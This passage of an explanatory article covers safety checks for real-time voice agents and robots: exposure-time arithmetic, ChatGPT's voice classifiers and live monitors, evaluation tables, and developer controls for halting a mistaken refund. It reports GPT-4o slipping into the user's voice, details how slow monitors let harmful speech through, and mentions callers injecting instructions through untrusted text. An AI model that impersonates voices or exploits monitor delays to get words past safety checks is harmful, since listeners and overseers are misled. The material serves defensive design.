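# Safety interventions for real-time voice agents and robots

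## Why speech and movement need safeguards that act in time

A real-time voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and answers within a second or so of hearing someone speak. Telephone assistants, the voice modes of chatbots and live translators are examples. Robots controlled by an AI model face a similar constraint, since they are often moving while the model is still working out the rest of the movement. Both stream their output, delivering it piece by piece as the model generates it. Developers use safety interventions to block, change or interrupt harmful output. Much of this practice was developed for written chatbots, where there is usually time to check an answer before anyone reads it.

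Suppose a bank's customer asks a chatbot about an account, and the model writes a reply containing another customer's access code. OpenAI offers developers guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that can block, change or interrupt its output. In the default mode, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, all the checks finish before the reply appears. The program discards the reply and the customer sees a refusal, but has to wait for the checks to finish. If developers switch streaming on, the checks run while the text is being displayed, and offending content "may briefly appear". Even then, the program can clear the screen, and the customer may not have read that far.

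If a voice agent speaks the same reply to a caller, the caller hears the first digits of the code before a check reaches the end of the sentence. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* warns developers who use the company's current voice model that corrective instructions "cannot retract audio the caller has already heard". A robot arm swinging towards a worker's hand is even harder to stop in time, because its momentum keeps it moving for a while after the command to stop.

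Irrevocable output is speech that someone has heard or movement that a machine has made. People can correct it or compensate for it, but they cannot withdraw it. Output becomes irrevocable at the release point, when a device plays the generated audio or a command reaches the motors. A buffer is output that the system holds briefly before release so that it can be checked. Exposure is the harmful output that reaches people after a fault starts and before an intervention takes effect.

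A system can still cancel any output that remains in its buffer. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, formalizes this. At each clock tick, the system plays the first part of its buffered audio and keeps the rest. When the user interrupts, the system empties the buffer, so nobody hears the remaining speech the model generated.

Output that cannot be taken back is not always serious. An agent that gives the wrong opening time for a shop can correct it in the next sentence, and a caller who is still on the line loses only a few seconds. A correction cannot undo the disclosure of a secret, because the harm is that the listener now knows it. If a robot hits someone, the injury can only be treated or compensated. Sometimes whether a correction works depends on what the listener does next (a wrong dose of medicine can be corrected until somebody swallows it). A designer can therefore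 reasonably let an agent risk giving a wrong opening time and correct it afterwards, but a safeguard against disclosing secrets or hitting people has to act before the release point, or so soon after it that very little has been released.

### Cascaded, turn-based and full-duplex systems

How early a check can act depends on the voice system's design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) describes three designs that ChatGPT has used in succession.

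A cascaded voice system, such as the original ChatGPT voice mode, is a chain of speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser. It is slow because each stage waits for the one before, and it loses tone of voice at the first step, where sound becomes text. But it makes safety checks easier, because the complete reply can exist as text before the synthesiser makes a sound. Developers can then check the whole reply, as OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* notes, just as they can with a text chatbot. Faster cascades lose part of this advantage because they pass text to the synthesiser while the language model is still writing. The cascaded design is older than its rivals, but most entrants in a 2026 research competition on conversation with interruptions still used cascaded or partly cascaded systems. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), a study of the competition,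 attributes this to their modularity and controllability.

A turn-based voice model takes in and produces audio but waits for the user's turn to end before it replies. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way. The system guesses when the turn has ended by using voice activity detection, software that decides whether someone is speaking. A pause for thought or a noise in the room can mislead it. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), explains that the system cuts the user off if it guesses too soon and feels sluggish if it guesses too late. The system also uses this detection for barge-in, when a user interrupts it while it is speaking. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes a setup in which the server cancels the reply in progress, and either the server or the user's device discards the unplayed audio. A safeguard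 can use the same mechanism.

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 overview from DeepLearning.AI, compares it to a telephone call and the older turn-based model to a walkie-talkie. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released that month, is full-duplex. A turn-based model takes in the user's whole turn, while a full-duplex model works through short chunks, as brief as 80 to 100 milliseconds in *D2* (2026), a method for converting turn-based models into full-duplex ones. In *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the model reads 80 milliseconds of the user's speech and emits one token, either a piece of a word or a timing signal such as a pause. It repeats this 12.5 times a second, whether or not anyone is talking. Not every system called full-duplex does this much, and *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*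 (2026) found the term used for substantially different capabilities. Full-duplex speech complicates safeguards because replies no longer have clear boundaries. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live gives developers no event to mark the end of a spoken response, so a rule such as "check the whole answer first" needs someone to define what the whole answer is.

### The pace of conversation and of machines

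Holding back every reply until a check has finished would disrupt conversation, because people leave so little silence between turns. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) compared ten languages and found that the average gap between turns in each was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that mean as 208 milliseconds, with averages of about 7 for Japanese speakers and about 469 for Danish speakers. A later study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 milliseconds.

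These gaps are shorter than the time a person needs to prepare a word. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put that time at over 600 milliseconds and infer that people begin to plan their answer while the other person is still talking. They also cite evidence that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to go with refusals and other unwelcome responses, and that listeners in experiments took gaps of 600 milliseconds or more as a sign of such responses. A voice agent that pauses for a second before each "yes" may therefore sound reluctant, although this research was on conversations between people, and callers may make allowances for a machine.

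OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o could respond to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds, and in 320 on average, which it called similar to human response time. Agora's *OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) found longer delays when it played recorded speech to the ChatGPT app on a phone through an artificial mouth, with thirty trials per condition. GPT-Live took about 1.1 seconds to make its first sound, and the earlier turn-based mode took about 0.2 seconds longer. Agora discloses that it sells networking for live audio, and it tested only one device in one place. Its measurements also included delays from the phone, the network and playback, which probably account for much of the difference from OpenAI's figure.

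Some research models start responding much sooner. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists response times on a standard benchmark of 0.07 seconds for Nvidia's PersonaPlex and 0.27 seconds for Kyutai's Moshi, both full-duplex models. Part of Moshi's speed seems to come from responding too readily, since it also took the turn in about 98% of the clips in which the user had only paused.

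A robot arm's controller typically receives a new command between a hundred and a thousand times a second, so each command governs one to ten milliseconds of motion. The AI model that chooses the movement is usually much slower. An arm moving at one metre per second travels one centimetre in ten milliseconds. A simple check that runs between two commands can act within about that distance, but a check that takes most of a second cannot.

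### Exposure time

A single formula relates these quantities:

Exposure time = max(0, D + S − B)

Here D is the time from generating the fault to detecting it, S is the time a stop takes to work, and B is the delay between generating output and releasing it. The formula uses a maximum because exposure cannot be negative. If detection and stopping together take less time than the release delay, none of the fault is released.

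Suppose D is 0.8 seconds and S is 0.2 seconds. With no buffer, the caller hears one second of speech, or about 2.5 words at 150 words a minute. If those words are digits of a four-digit code, a caller who has heard two of them has only 100 possibilities left to try instead of 10,000. A one-second buffer would prevent this exposure, but it would delay every reply by a second, including the great majority that contain no fault. By Agora's figures, this would nearly double GPT-Live's response time. In a full-duplex conversation, the buffer would also delay acknowledgements, so an "mhm" meant for one phrase would arrive during the next.

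A robot arm moving at one metre per second still travels 0.9 metres in a second if it brakes evenly over the last 0.2 seconds. Engineers therefore base the separation distance between people and robots partly on stopping time. Buffering also works less well for movement than for speech. If each motor command were held back for a second, the arm would act on a view of the room that is a second old, and a person can walk into its path in less than that.

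The person on the line can also act as the detector. Agora found that GPT-Live fell silent about 1.4 seconds after a deliberate interruption, long enough to say three or four more words. The time the listener needs to notice the fault adds to that delay. GPT-Live took half a second longer to stop than the turn-based mode, but in thirty trials with background speech it never stopped by mistake, whereas the turn-based mode stopped in twenty and the cascaded mode in all thirty. Automatic checks, including those that OpenAI runs while GPT-Live is speaking, face much the same tradeoff, since waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but increases D. The formula covers only the faults that a check catches. If the check misses one, the exposure lasts as long as the fault does.

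Some systems produce audio faster than the device plays it, which creates a lag between generation and playback without delaying the user. OpenAI states in the documentation for its turn-based interface that the server "will produce audio faster than realtime", which leaves unplayed audio on the user's device. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) reports that speech models of this sort can generate over 100 tokens a second, while playback needs about 12.5. At eight times playback speed, a word that comes x seconds into the reply is ready after x/8 seconds, so it waits for 7x/8 seconds before anyone hears it. If a check and stop together take one second, they have time to finish before the user hears any fault that comes later than about 1.1 seconds into the reply, so only the opening needs a deliberate buffer.

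*A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same difference in speed as a buffer during playback, which developers can instead use for reasoning. The model in *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* generates eight silent reasoning tokens for every two that it speaks. At 100 tokens a second, that leaves 20 speech tokens a second, only 1.6 times what playback needs. The same one-second check would protect the reply only from about 2.7 seconds onwards.

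Generating audio faster than it plays can also work against a safeguard. A model running at eight times playback speed produces eight seconds of audio in the first second after a fault begins. If the safeguard then only halts generation, the device will still play that audio. OpenAI therefore instructs developers who need to block speech to mute the output, discard the queued audio on the device, and send the model a correction.

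A full-duplex model that generates frame by frame gains little of this free time, because each frame depends on what the user is saying at that moment and can't be generated in advance. According to Chen and colleagues, the system must process each 80 milliseconds of audio within 80 milliseconds, or frames queue up and the delay grows without bound. Go and colleagues measured one step of Moshi at about 35 milliseconds, which leaves about 45 milliseconds spare in each frame. The model can't save this time for later frames, because it has to wait for the user's next 80 milliseconds of audio. Go and colleagues used the spare time to feed retrieved text into the model. A step with 256 frames of text took 62 milliseconds, which was within the limit, but a step with 600 frames took 86 milliseconds and exceeded it.

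Both papers are about responsiveness, not safety, but their timings limit how a safety check can work. A check inside the loop would have a few tens of milliseconds to run. A slower check has to run alongside the loop, on speech that is already on its way to the listener. Even a full frame of lag would reduce the exposure in the worked example only from 1 second to 0.92 seconds. Any larger margin requires a deliberate buffer, but Uberti and Malkani describe minimising buffering throughout GPT-Live to keep its responses under a second.

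## How ChatGPT's voice modes check speech as it is spoken

OpenAI has built two generations of ChatGPT voice models that take in and produce audio directly. The turn-based GPT-4o powered Advanced Voice Mode from 2024, and the full-duplex GPT-Live replaced it as the default in July 2026. OpenAI published a system card for each model, describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it added.

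Both generations combine safety training with separate checks on the model's speech. If training leads the model to decline a harmful request, there is no harmful speech to stop. But training sometimes fails, and the checks then have to respond while the model is speaking.

### GPT-4o's voice-match classifier

GPT-4o is a single neural network that handles text, images and sound, and nothing in such a network limits it to one voice. In the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, OpenAI names fraud by impersonation as a risk of voice generation. It also reports that in rare instances during testing, the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI does not explain why, but a likely reason is that the model generates audio by continuing the conversation so far, which contains the user's voice as well as its own. Text chatbots have no real equivalent of this fault, because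 it lies in the voice and the words may be harmless.

As its first defence, OpenAI trained the model to use a preset voice, whatever the user sounded like. It created the preset voices with voice actors and put a sample of the chosen one into the system message, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. In post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave, every audio example paired the conversation with an ideal answer in the sample's voice, so the model learned to take its voice from the system message.

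This did not remove the fault completely, so OpenAI added a classifier, a small separate model that sorts its input into categories. While GPT-4o was generating audio, the classifier checked whether the speaker in the output matched the chosen preset. If not, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation.

OpenAI reports that the classifier's precision in the test was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so four or five of every hundred conversations it flagged contained no meaningful deviation. Recall was 1.0 in both groups, so the classifier caught every deviation that OpenAI considered meaningful.

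A false alarm ends the conversation, perhaps mid-sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may have disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary, and calls this a matter of product quality and usability.

The precision figure does not show how often the classifier disconnected normal conversations in practice, because precision depends on how common wrong voices are in the conversations tested. Suppose the model uses a wrong voice in one of every 10,000 real conversations. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones, and in real use it would make about 400 false disconnections for each correct one. If only 1% of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the same precision implies about four false disconnections for each correct one. OpenAI did not publish the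 make-up of the test, so the true ratio could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

The perfect recall is also uncertain because OpenAI does not say how many samples it tested. The test included speech in the other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. By a standard rule of thumb, even if a test had no misses in 300 samples, the true miss rate could still be up to about 1%.

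OpenAI also scored the classifier over whole conversations, so the score doesn't measure how quickly it recognises a wrong voice. A classifier that needs two seconds of speech can score 1.0, and so can one that needs half a second. Turn-based models usually generate audio faster than the device plays it, so the classifier may have stopped some wrong voices before anyone heard them, but OpenAI gives no figures for this. A short delay is probably tolerable for impersonation, because a fraudster needs much more than a second of someone else's voice, though a user who hears a second of their own voice may find it unsettling.

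### What a transcript leaves out

To catch harmful words, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation classifier over transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o said, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories. It was stricter about erotic and violent speech, which it thought might be more evocative aloud than in writing. If the transcript showed that the user had requested such content, OpenAI blocked the answer.

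With a turn-based model, a fast check of the user's request can finish before the model starts speaking. This advantage shrinks with a full-duplex model, which may already be speaking while the user is still making the request. A check of the request also can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent request. That requires checking the output, which has to wait until there are enough words to transcribe and judge.

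A transcript also leaves out everything about speech except the words, including the tone that can make "well done" praise or mockery. OpenAI mentions that text does not capture background noises, sound effects or unfamiliar voices in GPT-4o's output. Text does not capture music either, and OpenAI built separate filters to detect and block it. For the early limited release of Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing.

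External testers worried that false information would be more persuasive if the model delivered it emotively. OpenAI's experiments on political opinion, with over 3,800 participants, give some reason to doubt that GPT-4o's voice was unusually persuasive. Its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of human speakers did, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. However, the experiments did not compare emotive delivery with flat delivery.

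Some requests are harmful only because of how the model arrives at the answer. If a user plays a recording of a stranger and the model replies with the stranger's name, a text classifier that sees only the name cannot tell whether the model recognised the voice or the speaker had introduced herself. OpenAI addressed this through training, and reports that GPT-4o correctly refused to identify speakers by voice in 98% of test cases, up from 83% in an early version. The model's accuracy on requests it should answer, such as identifying the source of a famous quotation that someone reads aloud, rose from 70% to 83%.

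OpenAI used the same approach for requests to guess things about the speaker. It trained GPT-4o to refuse to judge traits that can't be inferred from a voice, such as intelligence, and to hedge about those that can, such as accent. The share of these requests it handled correctly rose from 60% to 84%.

### Turning written tests into speech

By 2024, OpenAI had many written safety tests, which it reused to test GPT-4o on speech. Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech synthesiser, read each prompt aloud, GPT-4o answered, and a classifier graded a transcript of the answer. OpenAI reports that 95% of answers to written prompts were "not unsafe", compared with 93% of answers to spoken prompts. It also measured whether the model avoided refusing harmless requests, with scores of 81% for text and 82% for audio.

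OpenAI concludes that refusals learned in text carried over to speech, and the figures support this for the kind of speech it tested, although the model still gave seven unsafe answers in every hundred, compared with five for text. The test prompts were synthetic speech, much cleaner than real calls, and OpenAI points out that they may not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk (several people speaking at once) of real use. The synthesiser can also misread a prompt, especially one that contains code or equations, and the test may then wrongly attribute the error to the model.

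OpenAI gave GPT-4o the same tasks in three of OpenAI's preset voices and in 27 English voices from speakers in many countries, and found no variation in the model's safety behaviour.

Other differences seem to have mattered more. OpenAI reports "anecdotal evidence" that the model's safety behaviour became less robust when the incoming audio was poor, noisy or echoing, or when someone interrupted the model, intentionally or not, while it was generating speech. These conditions are ordinary on a telephone or in a kitchen, but a benchmark that plays one clean recording and waits for the answer would include none of them. More than 100 external testers also probed GPT-4o by hand in four phases, but they held extended real-time conversations, through the iPhone app, only in the last phase.

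### GPT-Live's graded responses

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's. They run during the conversation because GPT-Live often has no finished request or answer to check. When they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can interrupt the model, steer it towards a safer response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text, or, in higher-risk cases, end the voice conversation.

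OpenAI does not specify whether these checks work on sound, transcripts or both. In an October 2025 document on user safety, it wrote that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, so some may work on sound directly.

The responses differ in how they handle speech that is already on its way to the listener. Steering affects only what comes next, so it suits a conversation drifting towards something harmful, such as a story slowly turning sexual. An interruption cuts off the current sentence, and its value depends on timing. If the model is naming a lethal dose, an interruption just after the number prevents almost none of the harm. The spoken message can tell the listener why the model has stopped. Text on a screen helps only people who are looking at it, and many people use voice because they are driving or have their hands full.

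Ending the conversation is the most complete way to intervene, but it can itself cause harm, for example by suddenly cutting off a person who is talking about suicide. For such conversations, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support procedures to voice, which include offering an expert-vetted crisis helpline.

Milder responses also let a system act on weaker evidence. Suppose that letting a harmful passage continue is ten times as bad as steering the model away from a harmless topic, and exactly as bad as hanging up on an innocent user. If both responses would prevent the harm, steering is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11, but hanging up is worthwhile only above 1 in 2. When a monitor checks a sentence as it is spoken, its estimate of the chance of harm will usually reach the lower threshold some words earlier. GPT-4o's voice check could only disconnect, so it needed fairly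 strong evidence before acting. OpenAI does not publish GPT-Live's thresholds, so it is unclear how far its designers take advantage of this.

Several of GPT-Live's safeguards work on a longer timescale. OpenAI says its automated monitors for biological and chemical risks may end the call, and may degrade the service for users who repeatedly try to misuse it. OpenAI can also take action against the user's account. It says parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may be notified of signs of possible self-harm. At the end of July, OpenAI added SynthID, a watermark that software can detect in supported audio generated with GPT-Live. The watermark helps people establish where a recording came from, but doesn't affect the call itself.

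GPT-Live uses predefined voices, as GPT-4o did, and OpenAI reports safeguards against imitating real people. In early tests, red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) found that the model already complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI gives no precision or recall for a voice check this time, so outsiders can't tell whether the false disconnections of 2024 have become rarer.

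### Delegation to a stronger model

When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live delegates it to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, and can keep talking in the meantime. OpenAI states that the delegated work reflects that model's safety training.

If a caller asks for help with a chemistry procedure and GPT-Live passes the question to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5's training determines whether there is an answer to read out. GPT-Live's own training governs whether it delegates, what it says while it waits, how it words the spoken reply, and how it responds when it answers by itself. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, the two models share the context of the conversation, so GPT-5.5 does not receive the question in isolation.

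Delegation could make checking easier because GPT-5.5 produces its result before GPT-Live speaks it, and GPT-Live can fill the wait with conversation. A safeguard could therefore check the whole result before it is spoken, much as in a cascaded system, without adding any silence. OpenAI does not say whether it holds results back for checking. A check on the result also would not cover GPT-Live's paraphrase of it.

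The arrangement also affects where the most serious risks lie. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating models' catastrophic risks, OpenAI concluded that neither GPT-Live-1 nor the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini could plausibly reach the "High" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement without delegation. The voice models cannot run code and had little access to tools of their own at launch. Expert knowledge that could help someone build a weapon comes mainly from the delegate, which has the safeguards of a flagship text model. Harms from tone, companionship or the handling of a distressed caller still come largely from the voice model, because it speaks to the user.

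The delegate can also change while the voice model stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep replacing the delegate with newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* introduced a version for outside developers. In that version, GPT-Live-1 delegates to whichever models and tools it is paired with, so the safety training behind an answer depends on the pairing. The test results in the July card are for GPT-Live with delegation as OpenAI deployed it in ChatGPT.

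### Tests with real and synthetic speech

OpenAI built two new sets of voice safety tests for GPT-Live. The first uses recordings of real conversations from users who agreed to share them. OpenAI removed or disguised personal information, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and graded it for safety. OpenAI's description leaves it unclear whether the model received the recording or the transcript.

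OpenAI built each category around hard cases, conversations in which the models behind Advanced Voice Mode were not yet responding ideally, so the scores do not show how often GPT-Live fails in everyday use. A score of 1 means every response was acceptable.

| Real prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
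| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

For the second set, OpenAI generated written prompts from its safety policies, targeting difficult and rare cases, and converted them into speech. It used a similar method for GPT-4o, but this time it wrote the prompts specially and focused on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly.

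| Synthetic prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
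| Gore | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

These scores come from tests that graded the models' own responses. DeepLearning.AI's overview, *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, wrongly describes them as rates at which the models flagged disallowed content. OpenAI uses a similar measure for its text models. According to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, another language model grades each response on whether it contains anything the relevant policy disallows.

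On synthetic self-harm prompts, the larger model's rate of unacceptable responses fell from 28% to 2%. The improvement on illicit behaviour is perhaps the most convincing, because it is large in both tables and for both model sizes. The mental health results are less encouraging. GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic prompts but still failed on about one in six, and it did not improve on real prompts.

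OpenAI's choice of prompts probably exaggerates the new models' gains somewhat. If two models each failed on a tenth of all prompts, but on unrelated ones, they would be equally safe overall. Yet on a test made up entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0 and the new one 0.9. OpenAI's selection was clearly milder than this, since Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.96 in two categories of the real set (a response can be less than ideal without breaking a policy).

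This makes it harder to dismiss the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 in the emotional reliance score on real prompts, which covers responses that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI calls the regression slight and not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly produce a difference of this size. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but with 200, for example, a simple calculation puts the true change anywhere between a fall of about 0.13 and a rise of 0.01, so the data are compatible with both no change and a substantial decline.

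On synthetic prompts, the emotional reliance score rose instead, from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that synthetic prompts present clear risks based on a policy, and good scores on them indicate that the safety training works for such cases. Real conversations are more ambiguous and have longer histories, and some users persistently try to steer the model towards unsafe output. The failures can also be subtler and less severe.

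The tables fit this explanation fairly well. The larger Advanced Voice Mode model scored lower on synthetic prompts than on real ones in all six categories the two sets share. GPT-Live-1 scored at least as high on synthetic prompts as on real ones in every shared category except mental health. New training seems to have fixed the clear-cut cases more thoroughly than the messy ones. A developer who tested only with synthetic speech would have seen the emotional reliance score improve by 19 points and had no reason to look further.

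Checks that run during a sentence are also poorly suited to catching emotional reliance, which can grow over weeks of conversations in which every reply is harmless. During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users expressing shared bonds with the model, in remarks such as "This is our last day together." Interrupting the conversation at that point would not make sense. For GPT-Live, OpenAI is introducing longer-term measurement of emotional reliance after launch, which seems to suit the problem better.

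### What OpenAI has not measured in public

Both tables show grades for the model's responses. OpenAI has published no separate results for the live checks that can steer or interrupt those responses. Its red teamers did not test the checks either, because they worked on the model without system-level safeguards, which is a sensible way to find out what happens when the checks miss something.

The most important figure OpenAI doesn't report is detection delay, the D in the formula for exposure time. At 150 words a minute, a monitor that detects 100% of faults still lets the listener hear seven or eight words of each one if detection takes three seconds, but less than one word if it takes 0.3 seconds. OpenAI also doesn't report how long the system takes to fall silent once an interruption is triggered, or how much audio it holds back, if any. The nearest public measurement is Agora's 1.4 seconds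 for GPT-Live to stop after a person interrupts it, and an internal stop signal may well be faster.

OpenAI has not published how often GPT-Live's checks interrupt conversations by mistake, although it did publish the precision of GPT-4o's voice check. Even a very low rate would affect many people. OpenAI says more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice features, including dictation, each week. If 50 million of them each had one spoken conversation a week, and the checks wrongly interrupted one conversation in a thousand, that would be 50,000 false interruptions a week.

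The July card also doesn't measure how much harmful speech people heard before the system stopped it. Its tables grade each response as acceptable or unacceptable, whether the harmful part lasted one second or thirty. The live checks probably cut some unacceptable responses short, so the scores may make actual use look worse than it is. Counting the harmful words heard per thousand conversations would settle this, but OpenAI would need to run the model and the checks together in real time to do so.

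Measurements from real use would help as well. In the system card for GPT-5.1, a text model, OpenAI distinguishes offline tests, which use conversations close to the worst case, from online measurements, which show how common a problem is among actual users. It reported early online results for mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm and suicide. OpenAI states that its monitoring of GPT-Live can also measure how common problems are, but the July system card includes no such figures. All of this concerns the GPT-Live models released in July, and OpenAI's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, also lists one for a later version, GPT-Live-1.1.

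### Google's disclosures on Gemini's live voice

Google discloses less about its comparable model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) is the model card for a system that answers continuous audio and video with speech. It reports results on three capability benchmarks, including a score of 95.9% on a test of reasoning about audio, but no safety scores. It lists the kinds of content that Google's policies prohibit and mentions automated tests, human evaluation and red teaming in general terms. It refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Flash Live is based on, for risks and safeguards. The Flash Live card describes no way to intervene while the model is speaking.

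For a related model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* includes a table of automated safety results. The table gives changes from the previous model instead of absolute scores, and its rows for harmful content cover written and image prompts, so it can't show whether safety training carries over to speech. OpenAI tested this for GPT-4o by running the same prompts as text and as speech.

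Google acknowledges a fault that resembles GPT-4o's slips into another voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that its live translator's voice may shift after a long pause, or stay stuck on one speaker when several people talk in quick succession. Another version of the document, *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, adds that the voice may change gender. Google lists these problems as known limitations, alongside trouble with accents and background noise, and reports no classifier that stops the speech when they occur.

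## What developers can do during a live call

OpenAI's checks in ChatGPT screen for content that is harmful in almost any setting. They don't cover a particular business's rules, such as a shop's thirty-day limit on refunds. A developer who builds a phone assistant on GPT-Live has to enforce such rules while the assistant is talking.

Suppose a caller wants to return headphones she bought 45 days ago. The assistant begins, "I can refund the full ninety dollars to your card today." The developer now has to stop both the promise and the payment, which takes more than one command.

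Audio travels between the caller's device or phone line and OpenAI. The developer's server joins the call through a second connection, which OpenAI calls a sideband. The server can use this connection to read what both sides say and send instructions to the model, but the server doesn't control what the caller hears. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI separated the audio from application logic so that a slow tool wouldn't delay the conversation. For the same reason, the assistant keeps talking while a slow safety check runs.

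### Stopping a promised refund

The server receives the assistant's words as transcript fragments, each with an approximate start and end time. A fragment may contain only part of a sentence, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, so the server joins the fragments and checks the text as it grows. For example, "I can refund" might be followed by "only purchases from the last thirty days".

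Transcripts of the caller's speech can also be wrong, especially about numbers. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played recorded lines to three voice agents that negotiate freight rates. GPT-Live's transcripts had an error rate of 1.5% on words overall and 2.9% on amounts of money. The two cascaded agents had an error rate of about 13% on amounts. All the recordings came from one speaker, so error rates could be quite different for a varied public.

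A small, fast language model reads the transcript as it grows. OpenAI suggests using gpt-5.6-luna with low reasoning effort and a reply as short as a single true-or-false field. The developer can give this model the refund rule and the purchase date. A larger model might judge an unfinished sentence better, but the assistant would say more words before that judgment was ready.

When the check detects the promise, the server first blocks the refund. GPT-Live cannot pay out money itself, so it delegates the task to a backend model, which sends the developer's application a request to run a refund function. The application marks the request as blocked and looks for that mark before it runs any function, including one already in the queue. This can prevent the payment completely, because no money moves until the application runs the function. OpenAI advises developers to keep an action blocked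 if its check fails or times out. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for the older turn-based interface, includes an example in which a separate agent on the server evaluates each refund, so the voice model does not make the decision.

The assistant may still promise the payment after it has been blocked. To prevent this, the server sends the model a corrective instruction, such as to stop speaking, refuse briefly and wait. The instruction can interrupt speech in progress. OpenAI tells developers not to copy untrusted user text into it, because that could let a caller give the model instructions. The server then receives an acknowledgment, which means only that OpenAI estimates the instruction has reached the model's context. The model may still respond before it has used the whole instruction.

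Part of the promise may also be queued on the caller's device. The instruction does not remove this audio, so the device has to mute its output and empty the queue. If a phone line connects directly to OpenAI, the developer has no player to mute and would have to route the audio through a relay they control. Playback should resume only once the old audio is gone, and OpenAI specifies that the acknowledgment is not a signal to resume.

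GPT-Live's mute command silences only the caller's microphone, so the model can keep generating speech and the backend can keep working. If a developer used it in this emergency, the assistant could still finish its promise but would no longer hear the caller's objections.

| Control | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the request in the application | The payment | Speech, and backend work already running at OpenAI |
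| Corrective instruction | The model's current sentence | Queued audio and backend work |
| Muting and emptying the player | Sound reaching the caller | The model's speech generation and backend work |
| Muting the microphone | The caller's voice reaching the model | The model's speech, its playback and backend work |

OpenAI recommends testing the blocked action, the corrective speech and the actual playback separately. If an assistant refused a refund but the application paid it anyway, a test that checked only the transcript would still pass.

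How much of the promise the caller hears depends on timing. Suppose the small model can recognise the promise from "I can refund the full", and the transcript arrives as the caller hears the words. If the check takes 0.6 seconds and the player stops 0.1 seconds later, the caller hears about two more words, "ninety dollars". OpenAI does not publish how quickly an instruction takes effect. If it takes 1.4 seconds, the time Agora measured for GPT-Live to stop after an interruption, then with an instruction alone the caller would hear five words after "full", "ninety dollars to your card".

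The check might be able to start earlier if transcripts arrive before the audio. Popoca Moran and colleagues attribute about 1.4 seconds of GPT-Live's response time to the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. But OpenAI does not guarantee that the text arrives first, and warns that text delivery can be uneven.

In both versions of the example, the caller hears the promise and the assistant has to take it back. This is tolerable when the promised refund has not been paid, but not when the assistant has read out another customer's access code.

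### How often to check

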